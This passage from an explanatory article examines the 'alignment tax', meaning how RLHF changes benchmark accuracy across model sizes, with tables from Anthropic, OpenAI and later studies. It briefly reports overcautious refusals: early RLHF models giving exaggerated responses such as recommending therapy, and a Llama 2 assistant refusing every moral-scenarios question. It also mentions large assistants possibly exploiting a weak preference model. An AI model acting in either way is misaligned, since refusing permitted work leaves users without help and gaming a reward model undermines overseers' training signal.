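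The lettered multiple-choice format can't explain the whole alignment bonus at 13B and 52B, because RLHF also raised those models' zero-shot scores on HellaSwag and Lambada, which don't use lettered options.

### The same models measured both ways

Robinson and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT on three benchmarks, giving both models five solved examples. The continuation column shows each model's best result from three ways of correcting the probabilities.

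| GPT-3 → InstructGPT | Continuations | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 57.4% → 58.4% | 41.4% → 77.4% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4% → 82.4% | 70.8% → 97.6% |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2% → 66.8% | 50.2% → 89.6% |

On OpenBookQA, the alignment bonus is 1 point with continuations and 36 with lettered answers. The true gain in knowledge probably lies in between. GPT-3's lettered score clearly understates its knowledge, since it scored 16 points higher with continuations. But continuations may also understate InstructGPT's knowledge, as they did for Llama3-70B.

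A continuation score partly measures how natural an answer sounds. When Robinson and colleagues put random capitals in the answer options, the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex fell by an average of 12.4 points with continuation scoring and 1.3 points when it answered by letter.

Lee and colleagues' detailed results allow the same comparison for pairs of base and assistant models of several sizes. These are the zero-shot scores for four of the eleven pairs, with the base model first.

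| | HellaSwag, letters | HellaSwag, continuations | OpenBookQA, letters | OpenBookQA, continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 25.1 → 25.2 | 62.7 → 59.8 | 43.6 → 59.8 | 39.0 → 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.1 → 34.5 | 72.7 → 70.0 | 64.8 → 76.2 | 43.2 → 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 25.2 → 44.9 | 78.5 → 77.2 | 75.6 → 81.0 | 44.8 → 46.4 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 25.2 → 86.3 | 81.0 → 80.7 | 85.2 → 91.8 | 51.0 → 50.4 |

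On HellaSwag, the lettered format shows no tax at 1B and a bonus that grows to 61 points at 24B. In the continuation format, the same models show a small tax that nearly disappears as size increases. On OpenBookQA, the lettered bonus is largest in the smallest model, the reverse of the HellaSwag trend. The continuation differences on OpenBookQA are mostly too small to interpret, because one percentage point is only five of the test's 500 questions.

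The lettered format of HellaSwag also hides an alignment tax in the 1B model. Both versions of the model score at chance in that format, so it can't show the 2.9 points the assistant loses when the test is scored by continuations.

Gu and colleagues recommend testing every model in both formats and keeping the better score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later series of open models, follows this rule. For Mistral Small on HellaSwag, the rule gives 81.0% for the base model and 86.3% for the assistant, a bonus of 5 points. Testing only with letters gives a bonus of 61 points, and testing only with continuations gives a slight tax. Gu and colleagues designed the rule for base models and left evaluating finetuned ones to future work, but it seems a reasonable way to measure an alignment tax too.

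### Low entropy and rigid answers

The formats so far all compare the probabilities of fixed strings. Bai and colleagues warn that this can go wrong after RLHF, which narrows the range of text a model is likely to write. If none of the strings on a test resembles what the model would write, the model may give them all tiny probabilities, and their order may mean little.

The clearest example is a gender bias test that measured how likely a model was to complete sentences like "The CEO was a" with words such as "father" or "mother". RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than base or context-distilled models to use any gendered word there, so noise would probably have dominated a comparison between the words. Anthropic then reversed the sentence, giving the gendered word and having the model fill in the occupation. With this wording, the larger models of all three kinds put about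 2–8% of their probability on the 76 listed occupations, enough for a fair comparison. The RLHF model's biases closely matched the underlying model's but were stronger, much like those of a context-distilled model sampled at a temperature of about 0.6.

RLHF can lower accuracy on lettered multiple-choice questions when the model becomes most likely to begin its answer with something other than a letter. Less varied output alone doesn't lower accuracy. If RLHF acted only like a lower temperature, the most probable letter would stay the most probable.

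*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the test format matters by giving MMLU questions to the assistant versions of Llama 2 and scoring each model twice, once by its most probable letter and once by the answer it wrote.

| Llama 2 Chat | Score by letter probability | Score by written answer | Questions on which the two disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 34.9% | 41.0% | 51.4% |
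| 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| 70B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 13.2% |

Scoring by letter probabilities lowered the two smaller assistants' scores by 6 to 7 points and the largest's by less than 2. Base models lack the assistants' conversational habits, so comparing the two across sizes with this method would show a tax in small models that partly comes from the scoring. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger gap for Google's Gemma-7B assistant, which scored 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by written answer. Most of its responses began by repeating the word "Answer:".

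Anthropic's lettered prompts already ended in "Answer:", so its assistants were less likely to open with a preamble and may have lost fewer points as a result. Any such loss would make the tax look larger and the bonus smaller, but the 13B and 52B models still gained.

Scoring by letter can also hide a loss of usefulness. The 7B Llama 2 assistant refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" subject. A test that only compares letter probabilities counts some of those questions as correct, even though a user would get no answer. Bai and colleagues expected tests based on sampled responses and human interaction to become the most relevant for RLHF models.

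### What a vanishing zero-shot gain means

In the simple model above, solved examples raise F, which could explain why the large assistants' zero-shot lead vanished in Anthropic's few-shot tests. If the base model and the assistant each have a K of 0.60 and five examples bring F to 0.95 for both, they both score 67.8% and the 9-point bonus disappears. If the bonus came from a higher K instead, the assistant would still score higher with five examples.

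On the lettered version of HellaSwag, Mistral Small's base model scored 25.2% with no examples, 74.6% with one and 82.0% with ten. It had not learned to predict everyday events from one example, so most of its zero-shot failure came from not handling the format. The assistant's lead shrank from 61 points to 12.

But examples don't always put two models on an equal footing. On lettered HellaSwag, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B led the base version by 20 points with no examples and still led by 19 with ten, though it trailed slightly in both cases when the test used continuations. Examples can even hurt a weak model. On ARC's Easy set with letters, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 67.4% with no examples to 37.9% with ten. Few-shot scores are therefore good evidence of what large models know, because those models can use the examples, but much poorer evidence for small ones.

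The method used to get answers from a base model can matter as much as the examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared base models using a more elaborate decoding method for step-by-step reasoning with instruction-tuned versions that could make repeated attempts. On zero-shot math problems, the tuned versions did worse, by 6.78% for LLaMA3-70B and 6.11% for Kimi-K2. Because the methods differed, the comparison doesn't cleanly measure a tax, but it shows that a large model's bonus can turn into a loss when the base model gets a better decoding method.

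The zero-shot bonus matters in practice because most people don't put solved examples in front of their questions. Someone who asks a chatbot what poison harms wants an answer, and a model that gives one more often is more useful to that person even if it knows no more than before. A company could add examples to every request, but they take up space in the context window and must suit the task, which is hard when users may ask for anything. The zero-shot comparison is therefore more relevant to a company deciding whether to release the assistant or the base model, while the few-shot comparison is better for testing whether training has damaged the model's knowledge.

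## What else changed with model size

Anthropic used the same architecture, pretraining text and human feedback for all seven models, but the same text or feedback can affect a small model differently from a large one. The RLHF runs also differed in length and stability. Most of these differences probably made the alignment tax in small models look larger than it would have from size alone.

The prompting experiments of 2021 limit how much these differences can explain. Prompting uses no preference model and no RLHF, yet the prompt lowered the small code models' scores and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. This evidence covers only programming, because on Lambada the prompt lowered scores by about the same amount at every size.

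### Feedback collected from 52B models

Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons were between responses written by 52B models, except for a few from tests in which workers compared models of different sizes. The preference models therefore learned to rank the kind of text a 52B model writes. A 13M model writes far worse text, with mistakes that were rare in the preference models' training data, so their scores may not reliably show which of its responses is better. If so, RLHF would still change the small model, and perhaps damage its other abilities, but improve its answers less.

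Bai and colleagues note in a footnote to their benchmark results that the feedback suited the 52B models and that this may have affected the trend. They think it probably also caused the instability they saw in small models' RLHF runs.

The training prompts had the same problem. 52B models had written most of the assistant's earlier turns in the conversations taken from the preference data, so a small model had to continue conversations it could not have produced.

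The feedback was of some use to small models, since workers judged that RLHF had improved them. Anthropic could have found out how much of the tax came from the mismatch by training a 2.7B assistant on comparisons between 2.7B responses. At about four comparisons per conversation, matching the size of the main dataset would have taken roughly 35,000 more conversations for that size alone.

The size of the preference model also matters. Bai and colleagues report this size only for the runs with split preference data. In one set, assistants of all seven sizes trained with a 52B preference model. In the other, each assistant trained with a preference model of its own size, and those trained with small preference models eventually did poorly when a 52B preference model scored them.

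The paper doesn't state which preference model scored each assistant in the benchmark runs. For later models, it describes training a series of preference models and then using them to train a series of assistants, which hints that each assistant was matched with a preference model of its own size. If Anthropic also matched sizes in the benchmark runs, the small assistants were trained with less accurate preference models.

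### One distillation teacher for every size

The prompted 52B model was the teacher in context distillation at every size, so the 52B model was learning to copy its own prompted behavior, and its loss fell to very low values. The smaller models probably changed more before RLHF began.

This could have raised or lowered the small models' accuracy. A strong teacher's predictions contain knowledge that a small model lacks, so training on them might raise its scores. But a small model might also lose some of its own skills when trained to match predictions that are beyond its ability.

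Askell and colleagues found a small tax on Lambada after distillation, but it did not depend significantly on model size, so distillation probably contributed little to the trend in the RLHF results.

### Unstable and unequal RLHF runs

Bai and colleagues stopped some RLHF runs early because the runs had become unstable, and they found that small models were generally harder to stabilize. They report this for the runs with split preference data, which used each response twice and limited responses to 32 tokens. The benchmark runs allowed 128 tokens and used each response only once, which was the least stable of the three settings in the paper. All seven model sizes used this setting, but it would have caused the most trouble for the small models, which were already harder to stabilize.

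An unstable training run can move a model far from its starting point without making it a better assistant, and so increase the alignment tax. Stopping a run early has a less certain effect. It leaves less time for forgetting, but the model may already have lost accuracy if the run had begun to fail.

Anthropic also trained its larger models longer because their training was more robust, according to an appendix on gender bias. Bias in the RLHF models seemed to grow with model size, and Bai and colleagues attribute that to the differences in RLHF training "rather than a more fundamental model-size trend". Those differences could also explain the benchmark trend, but they do not raise this possibility when discussing it.

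If longer training reduces accuracy, the 52B model was at a greater disadvantage and still did better, which strengthens the case that size protects a model. But the benefits of RLHF may also take time to appear. A small model might lose accuracy early in training and never reach the point where better question answering makes up for the loss.

Longer training could also hide a loss at 52B if the model's better grasp of the question format made up for facts it had forgotten. But the large assistants scored about the same as their base models on tests that included solved examples in the prompt, so any hidden loss on these benchmarks was probably small.

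Anthropic's main benchmark graph has only one RLHF result per model size, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training length. Testing each model at several points during its run would have separated the two. Anthropic tested its later 52B assistants this way, by having workers compare successive versions.

### Pretraining text per parameter

All seven models were trained on the same 400 billion tokens, so the larger models had less training text per parameter. The last column of this table comes from a formula explained below.

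| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Pretraining tokens before learning is predicted to slow |
|---|---|---|
| 13M | 31,000 | 50 billion |
| 42M | 9,500 | 130 billion |
| 197M | 2,000 | 470 billion |
| 810M | 490 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2.7B | 148 | 4.1 trillion |
| 13B | 31 | 15 trillion |
| 52B | 7.7 | 47 trillion |

A well-known 2022 estimate, often called the Chinchilla ratio after the model that came with it, is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With 400 billion tokens, the 13B model had about one and a half times that amount of text for its size, and the 52B model had less than half. The 2.7B model had seven times that amount, and the 13M model about 1,500 times. The two models that gained from RLHF, 13B and 52B, therefore had the least pretraining for their size.

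Extra pretraining text improves a base model, but it may make the model easier to damage later. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. They finetuned each version on Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on, but after finetuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and by about 2% on ARC. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

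They also added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters of small models they had trained themselves. The longer a model's pretraining, the more the noise hurt its ability to predict web text. Finetuning on math, code or questions and answers at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models with longer pretraining. These models had 15 to 90 million parameters and at most 128 billion tokens of pretraining. Anthropic's two smallest models are about that size and were trained on three times that much text.

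This could explain part of the alignment tax, since a model that is more sensitive to changes in its parameters should lose more of its base accuracy in any further training. But Springer and colleagues used supervised finetuning and left reinforcement learning to future work, and nobody has tested whether heavy pretraining made Anthropic's small models lose accuracy in RLHF.

Heavy pretraining probably doesn't explain where the crossover falls. OLMo-1B began to do worse after finetuning once it had been pretrained on about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while a 7B model showed no such decline at up to about 430. Anthropic's 13M and 42M models were far above the OLMo-1B level, and the 197M model was close to it. The 810M model was only slightly above the level at which the 7B model was still fine, and the 2.7B model was well below it. Sensitivity starts to grow before the decline appears, so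 these two models may have suffered a little, but heavy pretraining is a weak explanation for their tax.

A related study gives a similar division. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per turn. After each full cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly than before, and the smaller ones reached that point sooner. The relation was roughly

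T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token turns before learning starts to slow. The table above uses their unrounded exponent, 0.8269. At 400 billion tokens, Anthropic's two smallest models would be past that point, the 197M model just short of it and the others nowhere near.

The figures for the four largest models are extrapolations, and the formula comes from training that switched abruptly between languages. When the same researchers mixed the languages evenly, their three smallest models still slowed down, but the 27M model took about 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting level, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated.

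On this last account, heavy pretraining makes a model worse at learning new things. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue instead that the model learns new things more readily and forgets old ones. They blame the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model in a state where small changes to its parameters have large effects. If they are right, the learning rate schedule matters as well as the number of tokens per parameter. Either effect could produce a tax, because a model that learns slowly needs more training to become a good assistant, and one that forgets easily loses more of what it knew during that training.

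The seven Anthropic models were trained on the same amount of text, so each model's size determines its tokens per parameter, and no analysis of these models can separate the two. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) warns of the same difficulty in a comparison of models from several developers. It measured how much each model gained from further training, using test items that postdate the model's original training data. In three of the four models, the gain fell as tokens per parameter rose, from 0.09 at 555 to 0.05 at 2,740. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, was the largest and gained only 0.02, at 1,870 tokens per parameter. This is some evidence against size as the main protection, but four models are too few to settle it.

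Training a 13B model on about 1.9 trillion tokens would give it the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Anthropic's 2.7B model. If it then lost accuracy in RLHF, that would be evidence against the explanation based on size alone. Training on that much text was unusual in 2022 but soon became normal. Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the same ratio as Anthropic's 197M model.

### Sampling error and the number of runs

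A benchmark score is an estimate based on a limited number of questions. If a model passes a share p of n problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

HumanEval has 164 problems, so at a pass rate of 30% the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 164), or about 3.6 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 7 points higher or lower. Many attempts at each problem reduce the error somewhat, but 164 problems are still a small sample of the functions people want written.

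If two models took different tests, the error in the difference between them would be larger still, at about 5 points. But a base model and its assistant version attempt the same problems, and most of the luck in which problems the test contains affects both. Only the problems on which their results differ carry information about which is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the results are these:

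| | RLHF model passes | RLHF model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model passes | 45 | 4 |
| Base model fails | 12 | 103 |

The base model passes 49 HumanEval problems and the RLHF model passes 57, a gain of 4.9 points. Because both models are tested on the same problems, the standard error of the gain is 2.4 points, rather than the 5.2 points it would be with unrelated sets of problems. The RLHF model passes 12 problems that the base model fails, and the base model passes 4 that the RLHF model fails. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. A modest gain on HumanEval at one model size is therefore weak evidence by itself.

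The mean of the seven other benchmarks is more reliable. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points. If all seven tests had errors of about that size, the error in their mean would be less than one point. Sampling error can't explain the large losses in small models, though it matters more for the modest gains at 13B and 52B.

Averaging over benchmarks does not remove variation between training runs, because all seven scores at a given size come from the same assistant. A second run with different random choices could produce a better or worse assistant, and this variation was probably largest in the small models, whose training was least stable. Bai and colleagues do not report repeated runs or error bars for the benchmark curves, although they show error bars for gender bias and for detecting harmful requests. Springer and colleagues averaged over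 three finetuning runs for each version of OLMo-1B.

If the sign of Δ were a coin toss at every size, only 6 of the 128 possible patterns, or about 5%, would show a clean switch from tax to bonus somewhere in the series. The observed switch is therefore unlikely to be pure noise, but anything that changes steadily with size could produce the same pattern.

Only two of the seven models are above the crossover, and all seven share the same architecture, pretraining text and training recipe. They are therefore closer to one experiment than to seven independent ones as evidence about whether large language models in general escape the tax.

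### Equal training and equal alignment

Anthropic gave its models roughly the same training, so the resulting assistants were not equally good. Canale's alternative, training every size to the same target, could therefore change the measured tax.

Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate of how much more a smaller model must diverge from its starting point to reach the same preference score. Paid workers preferred the prompted 2.7B model to the prompted 52B model in 34% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.66 in preference score. A given increase in the square root of the KL divergence raised the score by about the same amount at every size. If RLHF adds one point to the 52B model's score, the 2.7B model would have to gain 1.66 points to match it, which takes 1.66², or about 2.8, times as much KL divergence. The 197M model, which won only 16% of its comparisons with the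 52B model, would need about seven times as much.

These figures are rough. The gaps between sizes were smaller when Anthropic compared context-distilled models in 2022, and the straight-line relation no longer holds when training goes on too long. But if losses grow with distance from the starting model, the small models' tax at equal helpfulness would be larger than on Anthropic's graph.

Matching the models at a lower level of helpfulness would instead change the large models' results. Raising the 2.7B model's score by 0.66 with RLHF would only bring it level with a 52B model that had no RLHF. At that level, the 52B model would need no RLHF, so it would show neither a tax nor a bonus from it.

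Whether two models are equally aligned can also depend on whether they are compared on helpfulness or harmlessness. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's RLHF models gave the same exaggerated responses to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that these models had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, because a model only has to recognize a harmful request and say it can't answer. A small model might therefore match a large one on harmlessness quite early but never match it on helpfulness.

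Even at the same level of alignment, the tax depends on the training method. Rofin and colleagues finetuned four models of about a billion parameters on Anthropic's data with a range of learning rates, and compared them at points where they fitted the data equally well. All of the finetuned models lost some general ability, but those trained with higher learning rates did worse on the six tests used to measure it.

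The learning rate may have put Anthropic's small models at a further disadvantage. The rate in RLHF was 1% of the pretraining rate, and small models often pretrain best at higher rates. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the best rate for their 5M model was three times that for their 314M model. If Anthropic's pretraining rates followed the same pattern, its small models also took larger steps in RLHF.

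The tax at a given size is perhaps best defined as the smallest performance loss with which any known method reaches a fixed level of alignment. Finding it would mean tuning the training separately for each size. Bai and colleagues list one group of settings for the whole benchmark sweep and call their search for good settings rudimentary. Small models might have lost less performance with settings tuned for them, which would offset some of the extra loss from training them to the large models' level of alignment.

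### Likely direction of each difference

| What differed with size | Likely effect on the measured trend |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons came almost entirely from 52B models | Larger tax in small models |
| Preference model size, not stated for the benchmark runs | Larger tax in small models if the sizes matched, little effect if a 52B model scored them all |
| The prompted 52B model was the distillation teacher for every size | Could go either way, probably small |
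| Small models' runs were less stable | Larger tax in small models |
| Some small runs may have stopped early | Could go either way |
| Each response was used only once (PPO's K = 1) | Larger tax in small models |
| Large models had longer RLHF runs | More forgetting at 52B, but also more time to gain from RLHF |
| Small models had far more pretraining text per parameter | Larger tax from 13M to 197M, little effect on the crossover |
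| RLHF learning rate was a fixed share of the pretraining rate | Larger tax in small models if their pretraining rates were higher |
| One reported result per size, without error bars | Random error, probably largest in small models |
| Small assistants ended up less helpful | Smaller tax in small models than at equal helpfulness |

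## Whether other model families show the same pattern

Anthropic trained one family of models with one recipe, so its result needs checking against models from other groups. The closest comparison is OpenAI's InstructGPT, with results published in March 2022 for models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. On several tests, the largest model lost the most performance after alignment training.

### How OpenAI's training differed

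Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages. First, they used supervised learning to train GPT-3 to imitate good responses written by about 40 contractors, who were chosen through a screening test. Second, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a preference model on every pair in each ranking, up to 36 pairs per prompt. Third, they used PPO to train the assistants on 256,000 responses, about eight for each of roughly 31,000 customer prompts.

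| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Seven, from 13M to 52B | Three, from 1.3B to 175B |
| Step before RLHF | Context distillation | Imitating written responses, with 10% pretraining text mixed in |
| Preference model | Size not stated for the benchmark runs | 6B for every assistant |
| Strength of the KL penalty | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Longest response in training | 128 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |
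| Harmlessness data | Yes | No |

OpenAI used a 6B preference model because 175B ones were unstable in training and made RLHF need much more compute. Using one preference model for all the assistants also makes the different sizes easier to compare, which avoids one of the doubts about Anthropic's sweep. But it means that the 175B assistant learned from a preference model 29 times smaller.

OpenAI did not train InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. It prioritized helpfulness in the training data, and the 175B model gave advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Learned refusals are therefore unlikely to have caused InstructGPT's drops in benchmark performance.

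### Losses at each size

OpenAI's abstract describes the losses on public tests as minimal. That applies to the final InstructGPT models, whose training had an extra component, described below. The appendix also gives scores for plain RLHF, which lacks that component. This table shows plain RLHF's change in points from GPT-3's score at each size.

| | Zero-shot, 1.3B | Zero-shot, 6B | Zero-shot, 175B | Few-shot, 1.3B | Few-shot, 6B | Few-shot, 175B |
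|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| QuAC | −3.1 | −0.6 | −8.0 | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 |
| SQuADv2 | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 |

QuAC, SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests in which the model answers questions about a passage in its own words. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and DROP often requires arithmetic or comparison. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

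RLHF lowered every score in the table, and the loss was largest at 175B in nine of the ten comparisons. On SQuADv2 with no examples in the prompt, the tax was 13% of the base model's score at 1.3B, 19% at 6B and 32% at 175B. The 175B assistant scored 43.7, slightly below the 1.3B assistant's 45.4, so RLHF had removed the entire advantage of a model more than a hundred times larger.

Part of the loss may come from how the reading tests score answers. They use F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer with the share of expected words that the model produced. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". If an assistant writes "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44", only three of its ten words match, so on a simple word count its F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 + 1), or 46%, although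 the answer is right. An assistant trained to please human readers may well write longer answers than a base model.

Solved examples show the model how long its answers should be, and on DROP they cut the 175B model's loss from 14.5 points to 7.5. They barely helped on SQuADv2 and translation, so answer length is unlikely to explain most of the losses on those tasks.

The appendix also covers three smaller classification tests, but their results are too erratic to show a trend. On one, which has 104 questions about what a pronoun refers to, plain RLHF raised the 1.3B model's few-shot score by 4 points and lowered the 175B model's by 14. On another, which tests whether a passage supports a conclusion, it raised the 175B model's zero-shot score by 14 points.

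On TruthfulQA, by contrast, plain RLHF improved results, and more so in larger models. With a prompt containing six solved questions, it raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 33 points at 1.3B, 39 at 6B and 50 at 175B. Anthropic also found an improvement that grew with model size.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

OpenAI's remedy, which the paper calls PPO-ptx, was to keep doing a little of the original training during RLHF. For a prompt x, a response y and a passage z from GPT-3's pretraining data, the method maximizes

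r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + γ ln π(z)

The first two terms are the preference score and the KL penalty, as in Anthropic's reward, except that π₀ is the model from the supervised stage. The third term rewards the model for giving ordinary text a high probability, which is the goal of pretraining. OpenAI set γ at 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every RLHF response, which doubled the training time.

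Here are the same comparisons with GPT-3 after RLHF with pretraining text mixed in.

| | Zero-shot, 1.3B | Zero-shot, 6B | Zero-shot, 175B | Few-shot, 1.3B | Few-shot, 6B | Few-shot, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
| QuAC | +2.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| SQuADv2 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
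| French to English | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |

With examples in the prompt, the tax nearly vanished on the reading tests and shrank by more than half on translation. Without examples, the mix recovered most of the 175B model's loss on SQuADv2 but almost none of the smaller models' losses, and it did little for DROP at any size. This suggests that the mix preserved reading ability, but that the assistants still answered in the wrong format for the tests unless the prompt included examples of the right one.

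Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as adding the pretraining term. OpenAI tried penalties up to a hundred times the usual strength on the 1.3B model, but its SQuADv2 and DROP scores never fully recovered, and its preference score fell a lot. The penalty holds the model near its starting point only on the customer prompts used in RLHF. The pretraining term covers text of all kinds, which is probably why it protects abilities that those prompts never use.

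Even with the mix, longer training lowered the 1.3B model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2. The scores were above GPT-3's when RLHF began, but when OpenAI doubled the length of the run, they ended slightly below GPT-3's.

Human ratings barely reflected any of this. Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a helpful few-shot prompt in 71%. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3. Adding pretraining text made little difference to their preferences, so a company that relied only on such ratings could have missed a 20-point loss in reading comprehension.

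### Whether the two results conflict

The choice of tests accounts for part of the disagreement. Anthropic used mostly multiple-choice tests, while OpenAI's largest losses came on tests where the model writes its own answer. Anthropic had only two tests of that kind, Lambada and TriviaQA, and TriviaQA was the only one of its tests where the large models showed no bonus. If Anthropic had included SQuADv2 and DROP, its large models might have shown a smaller bonus.

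The one test both labs used, HellaSwag, also gave different results. Anthropic's 13B and 52B assistants gained on it without examples, while plain RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's 175B model by 3.8 points. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a gap of that size isn't sampling error, and something in the training must matter. When OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RLHF, its models gained on HellaSwag at all three sizes, and the gain grew with size from 0.3 points to 2.6, which is much closer to Anthropic's pattern.

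OpenAI's recipe may have suited its largest model least, the reverse of Anthropic's situation. OpenAI searched a wide range of learning rates for the 1.3B and 6B models, but for the 175B model it was able to try only two, and it chose the final settings based on contractors' ratings. The 6B preference model may also have been too small, since a 175B assistant might be better than a smaller one at finding answers that the preference model wrongly rates highly. The evidence for this is thin. In a review of research on model size and safety, Canale describes the effect of an assistant's size on this kind of exploitation as weak, based on an experiment with two sizes.

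OpenAI also tested supervised models, trained only to imitate the contractors' responses, and their results differed from those of the RLHF models. Without examples in the prompt, their loss on SQuADv2 shrank with size, from 15.1 points at 1.3B to 12.1 at 6B and 6.6 at 175B. It also shrank with examples. On DROP without examples, though, the loss grew from 4.4 points to 11.7. The tax on the same three base models can therefore fall or rise with size, depending on the training method and the test.

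OpenAI's results are compatible with Anthropic's finding for 13B and 52B models, but they show that large models don't always avoid the alignment tax. Ordinary RLHF cut a 175B model's score on one test by a third, even though that model is well above Anthropic's crossover size. Large models seem able to keep their skills when the training recipe helps, for example by mixing in pretraining text.

### A 3B model trained on Anthropic's data

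In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data. They worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on conversations that users had shared online, then applied several forms of RLHF. Their main method repeatedly trained the model on the responses selected by rejection sampling.

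As the preference score rose, reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions, including both ARC sets, rose at first and then fell. Whether a 3B model's scores rise or fall overall on some of the benchmarks Anthropic used therefore depends on when training stops. This supports the suspicion that the crossover size depends partly on the length of training.

Lin and colleagues measured the loss relative to the conversation-trained model, not the base model. Their figures therefore leave out anything the model lost or gained in conversation training and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

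They tried several ways to reduce the tax, including early stopping, penalties for moving the parameters too far, and training only a small set of added parameters. Each of these reduced the loss but also lowered the preference score. The best trade-off came from a very simple method, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Lin and colleagues recommend an α of about 0.2, which keeps the averaged model much closer to its state before RLHF. For example, with an α of 0.2, a parameter that was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.80 after it becomes 0.56. They found that averaging this way reduced the tax without hurting the preference score.

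Lin and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging with a simplified model in which each version relies on a different set of clues, any of which may fail. An averaged model can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging should work best where the two tasks need similar features. The early layers of a language model handle basic properties of words that nearly every task uses, and averaging only those layers improved both the preference score and the benchmark results. Lin and colleagues therefore let the averaging ratio differ between the early, middle and late layers.

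They also compared averaging with replaying pretraining text, the idea behind OpenAI's mix. Replay used up to four times as much text as the RLHF data, but still did worse than averaging on two of the three groups of tests. This is a weak test of OpenAI's method, because the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data and OpenAI's mix used twice as many passages per response.

The gains on larger models were small. Averaging by layers raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, an assistant built on Mistral-7B, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Zephyr's win rate against GPT-4's answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. A second 7B assistant improved by similar amounts on reading and translation. The 7B experiments started from finished assistants, so they don't show how large the original tax was.

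A tax at 3B fits Anthropic's pattern, and so do the losses that Rofin and colleagues found when they trained four models of about a billion parameters on the same data. But neither study included a model above the crossover. A closer replication would train models of many sizes from a family such as Pythia on Anthropic's data and compare each with its base model. Pythia suits this because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order.

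### Base and tuned models on mathematics in 2026

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, which appeared in January 2026, tested eight pairs of open models on mathematics, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and some of its results reversed the pattern of 2021 and 2022. The small models gained a lot from instruction tuning on one test, while the largest ones gained little or lost. LLaMA3-3B rose from 29.0% to 67.2% on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With eight solved examples in the prompt, LLaMA3-70B fell from 95.4% to 91.5% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems.

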